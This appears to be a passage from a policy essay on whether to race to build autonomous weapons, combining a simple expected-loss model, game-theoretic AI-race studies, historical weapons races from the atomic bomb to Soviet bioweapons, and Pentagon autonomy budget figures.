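| **Attack has the advantage** | Most dangerous. Countries can protect themselves only with forces that threaten others, and striking first is tempting | A peaceful country can show its intentions by choosing defensive weapons, but pays heavily for them |
| **Defence has the advantage** | Countries may misread each other, but they can become secure without making others very insecure | Safest. Countries can defend themselves cheaply, and an aggressor's purchases give warning |

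Autonomous weapons differ in how useful they are for attack and in how easily a rival can tell what they are for. A ship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles can hardly seize territory, and its purpose is clear to a rival, although a navy could still use it to protect an attacking fleet. A loitering munition is more ambiguous because it can halt an advancing tank column or open an invasion. An observer also cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether it selects its own targets. A government that wants to guard against surprise without causing alarm therefore has good reason to begin with short-range defences, such as Iron Dome, and much less reason to begin with long-range weapons that search for targets.

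### A worked decision

A planner deciding on a particular programme needs probabilities as well as rankings. Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds the weapon if the planner's country holds back, and *q* the chance if it goes ahead. The difference between them, *q* − *p*, is the provocation effect. Let *L* be the loss from being surprised, *R* the loss that remains if both sides have the weapon, and *c* the cost of the programme. On average, holding back costs *pL* and going ahead costs *qR* + *c*. Going ahead therefore pays when

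*pL* > *qR* + *c*.

With the invented values *L* = 100, *R* = 40, *c* = 5 and *q* = 0.7, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.7 × 40 + 5, or 33. The expected loss from holding back is 50 if *p* is 0.5, which makes the programme worthwhile, but only 20 if *p* is 0.2, which does not.

When *p* is 0.2, whether going ahead is worth it depends on how much the programme provokes the rival. If it had no effect on the rival, so that *q* was also 0.2, going ahead would cost 13 and would be worth it. Once *q* rises above 0.375, it no longer is. But when *p* is above 0.45, going ahead is worth it even if it makes the rival's weapon certain, because the cost can never exceed 45. This helps to explain why so much official argument rests on inevitability. If a rival is likely enough to build anyway, the case for going ahead holds even if officials ignore provocation.

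They also need *R* to be well below *L*. Suppose that having the weapon too reduces the loss only from *L* = 100 to *R* = 80. At *p* = 0.5, the expected loss is then 61 for going ahead and 50 for holding back, so holding back is better. A matching weapon is worth having if it can stop the rival's weapon or deter its use. Radar-confusing foil gives no protection against the enemy's foil, so for weapons like it *R* is close to *L*.

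The sum assigns a value of zero to the case in which the country goes ahead and the rival does not, which has a probability of 1 − *q*. Sole possession might win a war or deter one, but it might also tempt a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided, or lead to accidents that no rival's weapon would have caused. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.7, sole possession would need a value above 43 to justify the programme.

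The models also leave out time. A rival that would have built the weapon anyway might build it five years sooner because of the programme, or might steal the programme's design. The military gain from being first depends on how long the lead lasts, so a lead of a few months may not justify the expense.

The calculation also compares building the weapon only with doing nothing. Suppose that, for the same cost of 5, a country could buy jammers, decoys and better training that halved the loss from a surprise and did not alarm the rival. At *p* = 0.5, spending plus expected loss would total 30, slightly less than for building the weapon. At *p* = 0.2, the total would be 15, less than half that for building. This hypothetical example is not evidence about real jammers, but it illustrates why the claim that no safer alternative would do as well needs its own evidence.

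Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *q*. Jervis observed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are, and that restraint is especially hard where a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake. A planner should at least write down an estimate of *q* as well as *p*.

### When a hedge can stay a hedge

A hedge, meaning research without a decision to build, should cost less than a full programme and provoke rivals less. Suppose it costs 2 and reduces the loss from a rival's weapon from 100 to 60, because engineers who understand the weapon can counter it sooner. If *p* is 0.2 and the hedge raises the chance of a rival weapon only to 0.25, the total cost is 17, which is better than holding back (20) and far better than building (33). If *p* is 0.5 and the rival's reaction is similarly small, the hedge's total cost is 35, almost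 as good as building.

Now suppose the rival cannot tell the research from a full programme and reacts as if it were one. At *p* = 0.2, *q* rises to 0.7 and the hedge costs 44, more than building the weapon outright. The hedge provokes the rival as much as a full programme would but gives the country less protection. Eric Drexler, who writes on the risks of advanced technology, describes this problem in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression."

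A hedge is most likely to remain a hedge when fielding the weapon requires something slow and visible, such as a new factory, large orders or the training of special units. A rival can then wait for those signs and still have time to respond. This is hard to arrange for autonomy. If an army already has thousands of remotely piloted drones with suitable sensors and processors, it could make them choose their own targets by installing new software, without opening a factory. Research on targeting software for drones already in service is therefore closer to fielding than research on an aircraft that has not yet been built.

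Public rules can help a little, but a foreign government cannot check whether a secret programme has passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09 or received a waiver.

Complete secrecy is another way to avoid provocation, at least for a while. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that South Africa hid its nuclear programme and had six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. But the example should worry a rival, because South Africa was hiding an arsenal. A foreign planner who suspects secret work has no reason to assume it is only a hedge.

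### Races in which haste causes accidents

A race can also hurt both sides before anyone uses the weapon against a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

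A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. With *e* at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
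| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. Knowing about capabilities also adds danger in two ways. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. And when enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

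This fits poorly with Heilmeier's list, which includes good intelligence among the remedies for surprise. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 50.

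Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state gains more by giving up a little safety. If each side knows the other's capabilities, the race is riskier than under secrecy only when decisiveness is high. At lower levels, this knowledge tends to make the race safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. In the example they plot, knowledge becomes riskier than secrecy above a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

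The case for speed is strongest if a short lead in autonomous weapons would decide a war, because being surprised would then be terrible, but that is also when a race would be most dangerous. If rivals can soon catch up because the underlying AI is commercial, as Work expected, the race is less dangerous and there is less reason to hurry. Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" rather than delay resembles the choice in the model, where a state lowers its safety to raise its score. That instruction makes most sense if a small lead would be decisive.

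In another version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause disasters too. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while the other shares the benefit. This version suits autonomous weapons better than a race with a single winner, since several countries can field them and an error by any one might start a fight. In the models, however, a disaster ruins every state equally. A swarm that attacks the wrong convoy, though disastrous for the people in it, would do that only if it led to a wider war.

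Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was behind and built faster. They chose the cases to fit the model and inferred decisiveness from how confident people sounded at the time, so the examples show that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

The length of a race matters as well. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, used a model in which developers imitate whoever is doing best. Suppose the prize is near and ignoring safety lets a developer work 50 per cent faster. If ignoring safety also carries a chance of disaster between about 33 and 78 per cent, careless developers take over even though everyone would be better off taking care. In their simulations, careless development spread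 less when some participants had many more connections than others, a finding more relevant to an industry of many firms than to two rival governments.

Several recent papers apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The stakes they model differ from those of autonomous weapons, because they assume that the winner might dominate the world or that everyone might lose control of the technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such dangers turn the race into a stag hunt, in which no state would want to race if the others held back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that this depends on how the fear of catastrophe compares with the fear of losing. Both states pause out of self-interest if catastrophe looks bad enough, and both race if it looks less bad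 and they are nearly level. In between, the leader may pause while the other state keeps going in the hope of overtaking it.

Their general lesson, that governments can change the game by changing what they believe they could lose, also applies to autonomous weapons. Their conclusion that restraint is in everyone's interest is harder to apply, because a drone that picks its own targets does not threaten anything like human extinction and may be very useful in battle. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China is not obviously racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if it hears often enough that a race is under way. If so, speeches as well as programmes can raise *q*, whatever the size of the prize.

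### Why inspection is hard to agree on

In both of the opening games, two countries are worse off if both build than if both hold back, so they should be able to gain from a treaty. Countries seldom sign one, and the usual explanation is that they fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a country can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. They argue that the real obstacle is that inspectors would also see things the country wants to keep secret.

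In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. But it must not learn so much from inspections that it would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build up its own forces. Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they would catch it at least 60 per cent of the time, but any inspections that would catch it more than 40 per cent of the time also reveal where to aim. Then no level of inspection meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the other state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

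The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because a foreign power can count them without permission. Military AI raises both of the problems described in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). As Katzke and Futerman summarise the paper's argument, inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they expose more secrets when a technology is closely integrated into a country's forces and economy.

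Autonomous weapons are especially hard to inspect. To confirm that a drone cannot choose its own targets, an inspector might have to examine its software, and would then learn how it recognises a target and perhaps how to fool it. The owner could also change the software after the inspector left. These problems give some support to the NSCAI's doubts about verification, at least for a ban on autonomy itself. They are a weaker objection to limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as the number of large launchers or where a country bases them. However, such limits would not cover small drones and would constrain autonomy only indirectly.

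A state might also agree to restraint in exchange for something other than its rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because each side would lose something it values by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two states. It would also be hard to offer to a military rival in AI, because discoveries shared for civilian use could improve the rival's weapons.

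Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These cases show that the conflict between proof and secrecy was common, though not that it was the only obstacle. Iraq is the most useful case for estimating *p*. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence and kept presuming that the programmes existed. A planner who treats a rival's refusal of inspections as proof that it is building the weapon can make the same mistake and set *p* too high.

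## Past weapons races checked against the archives

After a weapons race ends, historians can sometimes compare what one government feared with what its rival was actually doing. They can then judge how likely the rival was to build the weapon anyway, and whether the first government's programme made that more likely. In the first four cases below, the United States built weapons because of what it believed about a rival. In the other two, governments held back.

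### The German atomic bomb

American fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at the start. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the nuclear laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, but he refused to assume that the Germans knew less, which is consistent with Handel's later rule. That summer the United States moved from research to production.

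Germany's Army Ordnance office, by contrast, decided that nuclear research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed the work to a civilian agency, according to the Deutsches Museum in Munich. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that by the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, though they continued some research. Historians disagree about how well German physicists understood bombs, but scientists in both countries knew that fission might produce one, and their governments made opposite decisions. The Germans thought the effort too large for a country at war and doubted that anyone else would manage it either.

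The Allies were slow to accept that Germany would not get a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) writes that British scientists knew this as early as the summer of 1943, and British intelligence agreed by the end of that year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not persuaded. He wrote in January 1944 that the Allies could not disregard a German bomb until they had explained away German scientists' early interest and reports that Germany had enough raw material. Almost no evidence could have met this standard, since spies have nothing to find in a country without a bomb project. In November 1944, American investigators following the troops into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left because the project had lost its purpose, but his colleagues stayed. The United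 States first tested the bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and then used it on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

This history supports starting early. In 1942 nobody could rule out a German bomb, the side without one might have lost the war, and the secrecy of the American programme kept it from provoking Germany. By the last 18 months of work, the fear of a German bomb had lost most of its basis and no longer justified the project. Officials had another reason to finish, the war with Japan, but they had never set a point at which the German threat would stop counting as a reason. The project also helped arm a different rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet atomic bomb duplicated an American one, as the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* (1996).

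### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence had expected it, as Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. Most atomic scientists had been more accurate, predicting in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, according to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

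Washington now had to decide whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, made by splitting heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. The extra fuel is cheap, so the weapon's power has no natural limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

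The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, unanimously advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they objected that a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones would be a means of exterminating civilians. Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

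The committee's majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce the weapon within a decade. It also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if they succeeded, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using atomic bombs. In the earlier calculation, this means that having the weapon would hardly reduce the loss from a rival's. The members also recommended what amounted to a hedge. They supported "booster" research, in which a small fusion reaction makes an atomic bomb more efficient, and which would teach physicists a good deal about fusion. But they warned that no research could settle whether a hydrogen bomb would work short of building and exploding one.

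In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, the chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told President Truman that the five commissioners were divided. Lilienthal and two others opposed the weapon. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. Henry Smyth, who voted against, said that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the United States, and that two such programmes would intensify the arms race. They also believed the United States could detect the first Soviet test.

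Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), he asked his advisers, "Can the Russians do it?" They agreed that the Russians could, and he replied that there was no choice. An account from Oxford University Press says that he had decided beforehand and that the meeting took seven minutes. His question covered Soviet capability, but not whether Soviet leaders had decided to build the bomb or whether an American announcement would affect their decision.

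In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued the same day, Truman said the United States would "continue" the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His advisers had been uneasy about how far this first step would commit him. In their recommendation, which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes, they raised the question of whether a programme to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge the more fundamental decisions.

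Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1945, largely because spies reported that the Americans were. The American work had never had a very high priority. But in March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design, and Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, reports that Soviet leaders saw it as direct evidence of potentially major American advances. In June they ordered a study of their own and added a new team, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov.

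Even then, the stated Soviet aim was to test the existing data, and Goncharov found that the leadership put off any decision to build until Truman's announcement. A committee met within four days of it, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered work on a bomb. American tests spurred the programme. A month after the first full-scale American device exploded in November 1952, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists to make every effort. A second large American explosion, in March 1954, convinced the scientists that an effective design existed and must have two stages. They worked out the principle within weeks and tested a bomb based on it in November 1955.

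This is good evidence that the American programme hastened the Soviet one, but not that American restraint would have prevented it. Sakharov was sure it would not have. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes a 1989 passage in which he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would never have given it up. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness, and pressed ahead either way. Much of the Soviet record fits his view. By the end of 1948 Soviet physicists had two designs, including Sakharov's "Layer Cake" of uranium and fusion fuel. By mid-1949 officials had recommendations for a larger programme, and the search for a two-stage design began before the big American test of 1952.

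Sakharov is a strong witness, but he was a junior scientist in 1950, and Beria's officials had refused to show his team leader the intelligence reports. He was also writing about whether Stalin would have built the bomb rather than how soon. On timing, the American physicist Hans Bethe warned in a secret 1952 assessment that a public effort would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". Bethe also guessed that Fuchs's information would mislead the Russians, because the designs of 1946 were almost the opposite of the one that worked. Soviet scientists did spend years on the main design Fuchs had described and gave it up only at the end of 1953.

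York, writing in the 1970s without access to Soviet records, estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the example. The United States would have detected the first Layer Cake test in August 1953 and begun a crash programme of its own. York thought the United States would most likely have tested a two-stage bomb first, because Soviet scientists would have had no American test to show them that a better design existed. In the worst plausible outcome, the Soviets would have tested their two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they did, and the United States would have followed by April 1956 at the latest. York thought a few months' gap would have made no military difference, because building up a stock of weapons takes years and the United States had plenty of atomic bombs, including one as powerful as the Layer Cake.

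York's estimate leaves out politics. A Soviet hydrogen bomb with no American equivalent would surely have caused a larger crisis than Sputnik did. Still, Truman's decision gave the United States a lead of only about three years. Goncharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and so is not a neutral judge, considers the two countries level by 1955. The records suggest that the Soviet Union would very probably have built the weapon eventually, and that the American programme had a large effect on the timing.

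### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s the United States expanded its bomber force to counter a Soviet fleet that mostly did not exist. At an air display in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence then predicted a Soviet fleet of several hundred long-range bombers, and Congress voted extra money for American ones. Analysts found no such fleet in the photographs that U-2 spy planes took from 1956 onward. The Soviet Union had built a modest number of bombers and turned to missiles.

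After Sputnik, the fear spread to missiles. *"Sputnik-like" Events* (Lehman, 2016) describes how the press extrapolated from a satellite to a "missile gap", which became a central issue in the 1960 presidential election. Official estimates had allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. In September 1961, using pictures from the first spy satellites, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

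The analysts had little evidence of what the Soviet government had ordered, so they estimated what its factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by boasting of missiles he did not have. As in Truman's meeting, Americans had a fair idea of what their rival could do and treated that as a forecast of what it would do.

The Pentagon hurried its first missile submarines into service. Engineers cut an attack submarine already under construction in two and inserted a section for 16 missiles, so patrols began in 1960 instead of about 1965. President Kennedy, who took office in 1961, expanded the missile force further, even after the new estimates showed there was no missile gap. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, though the missile scare was only one of the causes.

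Lehman thinks the wider response to Sputnik was worthwhile, because the money for science and education strengthened Western economies and eventually helped to bring down the Soviet Union. The submarines were also worth having whatever weapons the Soviet Union had, since missiles hidden at sea could survive a surprise attack. But Lehman concedes that none of this discouraged Soviet adventures in Berlin and Cuba. Many historians think the American lead in missiles was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, and a large Soviet build-up followed. This fits the spiral model, although Soviet leaders also had ambitions of their own.

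In a smaller episode from the same years, a hedge worked well. Officials in Washington, confident in the Navy's rocket, had told the Army to stop work on launching a satellite, but the Army stayed ready to launch one anyway. The Navy's rocket blew up on the launch pad in December 1957, and eight weeks later the Army put the first American satellite into orbit.

### Multiple warheads

In the 1960s, American planners worried that the Soviet Union would learn to shoot down their missiles. The Soviets were installing interceptors around Moscow and building a much larger network, which Americans named the Tallinn system after the Estonian capital. Some analysts thought this network was the start of a nationwide missile defence. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, so that the defenders would face more warheads than they could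 stop.

The Tallinn system was a defence against aircraft. The one around Moscow was a real missile defence but small, with 64 interceptors. Many American analysts had come to doubt the alarming view of Tallinn before the first multiple-warhead missiles entered service in 1970. In 1972 a treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors. The United States kept fielding the multiple-warhead missiles, which the armed services had by then come to value as a way to cover more targets without buying more missiles.

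The Soviet Union tested its own missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads in 1973 and began fielding them about two years later. They were larger than the American missiles and could carry more warheads, and by the end of the decade American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the first American ones entered service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. The United States led for about five years and then faced a greater threat from Soviet missiles than it had at the start, though the Soviet Union might well have taken the same step without the American example.

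The early research is easier to defend than the fielding that followed. If Tallinn had been a missile defence and the United States had waited for certainty before acting, it might have spent several years unsure that its missiles would get through. The mistake was to treat fielding as the natural next step while the evidence for the threat was weakening.

### Radar-jamming foil

The foil strips that Handel wrote about, now called chaff, fill a radar screen with false echoes when an aircraft drops them. British engineers had them ready in 1942, but their commanders held them back for fear that Germany would copy the idea and use it in raids on Britain. Germany already had its own strips, but Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, had them shelved for a similar reason. Japan's navy also developed foil independently, as Handel would have expected.

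Britain moved first, on the night of 24 July 1943, when nearly 800 bombers dropped foil on the way to Hamburg. Twelve of them, about 1.5 per cent, failed to return, compared with roughly 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city. Attacks over the following days killed more than 30,000 people there.

Handel called the German policy "ostrich-like" and, in a passage that the National Academies quote, blamed it for the loss of the air battle over Germany. This overstates the foil's effect, because German controllers soon found ways to guide their fighters without precise radar, and by early 1944 the fighters were getting a new radar that the existing foil strips did not jam. In March 1944 the British lost 95 bombers in one raid on Nuremberg. Göring's decision still did harm, because if engineers had kept working on foil, they could have had a resistant radar ready before the British used foil.

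The British delay is harder to judge. Using foil in 1942 might have saved hundreds of bombers, although the Germans would then have adapted sooner. Waiting also meant that German foil did much less damage than it could have done a year earlier, which British commanders had partly intended. By mid-1943 British night fighters had better radar, and most German bombers were busy on other fronts. Unlike the Germans, the British prepared for enemy foil before using their own.

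### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Officials had concluded that biological weapons added little to the power of a country that already had nuclear ones, and they worried that poorer states would learn from American research a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Neither reason depended on trusting the Soviet Union. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

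The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical company, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. This is the clearest case here of a rival building a weapon while the other side held back.

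The Soviet Union's reasons for modernising its biological weapons programme are still uncertain because Russia has kept the main military archives closed. Scientific ambition was probably one reason. Stalin's purges and a political campaign against genetics had left Soviet biology weak, and military money was a way to catch up. Leading biologists told the government that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible and that the country was behind. Lehman notes that Americans had worried about a "bug gap" soon after Sputnik because of reports of a huge, advanced Soviet programme, but that the major modernisation came only several years later.

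Another possible reason is that Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating. Scientists who left the programme said their superiors had told them so. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that the United States had helped create this belief by using FBI double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work on germ weapons. If he is right, the United States stopped its programme while persuading its rival that it had not. But historians have not been able to show that the false reports influenced the leaders who approved the expansion, and officials who wanted the programme anyway would have found the story a convenient justification.

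Whatever the motive, American restraint did not bring Soviet restraint, and Sakharov thought it would not have done so with the hydrogen bomb either. This is strong evidence against relying on a pledge that nobody can check. It is a weak argument for keeping American biological weapons, because a stock of anthrax does not protect its owner from an anthrax attack. Vaccines, detectors and the threat of nuclear retaliation were more useful, and the United States could have all three without breaking its promise.

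### The cases compared

| Case | Belief | What the rival was doing | Decision and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might have one by 1943 | Research on a small scale | The US built one and first tested it after Germany's surrender |
| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union could build one | Studying designs, with no decision to build | The US led by about three years |
| Bomber and missile gaps | The Soviet Union was pulling ahead | Building few and bluffing | The US extended its lead, and a Soviet build-up followed |
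| Multiple warheads | A nationwide Soviet missile defence was coming | Defending Moscow, and elsewhere mainly against aircraft | The US led by about five years, then felt less safe |
| Foil | The enemy would copy it | Had already tested it | Both waited, and Britain gained an advantage for some months |
| Biological weapons | They were not worth having, whatever Moscow did | Expanding its programme in secret | The US stopped and was deceived, but not attacked |

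Handel's rule is largely right about what rivals knew. German, Soviet and British scientists were about as well informed as their opponents feared, or soon became so. The more serious mistakes were about what governments would do with the knowledge. These mistakes ran in both directions, so a planner cannot correct for them by always expecting less. American intelligence was late in predicting the Soviet atomic bomb and missed the scale of the germ programme. It also reported bombers and missiles that did not exist and, as Langan Riekhof and Lin add, weapons programmes in Iraq in 2002 that American troops could not find.

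Six cases are far too few to estimate how often building first succeeds. They are also famous, and races become famous mostly because somebody built something. If two governments each considered a weapon and dropped the idea, historians may never hear of it. A wider selection would include rival projects that disappointed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. Four of the six cases are nuclear, and the same country made the decision in all four, often with the same officials and laboratories, so they are hardly independent.

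The verdicts also depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and many of the best-informed guesses come from participants. York had run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Sakharov had spent years on the programme he was explaining. A state that held back might also have been warned by a rival's nuclear tests, but it would get no such warning of new drone software. Foil may be the closest of these precedents in that respect, since it was cheap, easy to copy and hidden from the enemy until its first use.

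## Statistics, surveys and war games

Political scientists have studied how often arms races end in war by listing disputes between states since 1816 and checking which ones followed a military build-up. They first needed a rule for when a build-up counts as a race, and analysts can apply the same rule to autonomous weapons.

### Is there a race in autonomous weapons?

Michael Wallace proposed one of the best-known rules for identifying an arms race in 1979. Under it, two countries are in an arms race if their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. They must also be roughly equal in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In a race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25 per cent.

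*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied this test to military AI and found no race. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepted that the United States and China were arguably close enough rivals to qualify, but he considered military spending on AI far too small. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile.

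But his figure is a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small budget can grow very quickly. It is also unclear which budget to measure. Wallace used total military spending, but one of Scharre's own examples of a classic race, between Britain and Germany before 1914, was mainly about battleships. A race in autonomous weapons could likewise occur while total spending grew at a normal rate.

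The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in the budget for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. According to the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aircraft and $1.2 billion for the software and other technology that the machines share. There was no earlier total to compare this with, but the Navy said its own part, $5.3 billion, was $2.2 billion more than the year before. That rise of about 70 per cent is far above Wallace's threshold.

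The autonomy funding in the Pentagon's FY-26 request covers more than autonomous weapons. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced the money by searching budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated", so the results include some funding for drones that a person flies and that don't choose targets.

The Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 to speed up the mass production of uncrewed systems. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

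Part of the jump is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official quoted in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* said that the request brought "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, and that the group would have up to five years to spend the money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion of it as follows:

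| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let machines work together | 4.5 |
| Training, exercises and personnel | 4.3 |

More than a quarter of the money is for defence against drones, and a rival has less reason to fear such defences. Less than a tenth is for software that would make the machines more autonomous.

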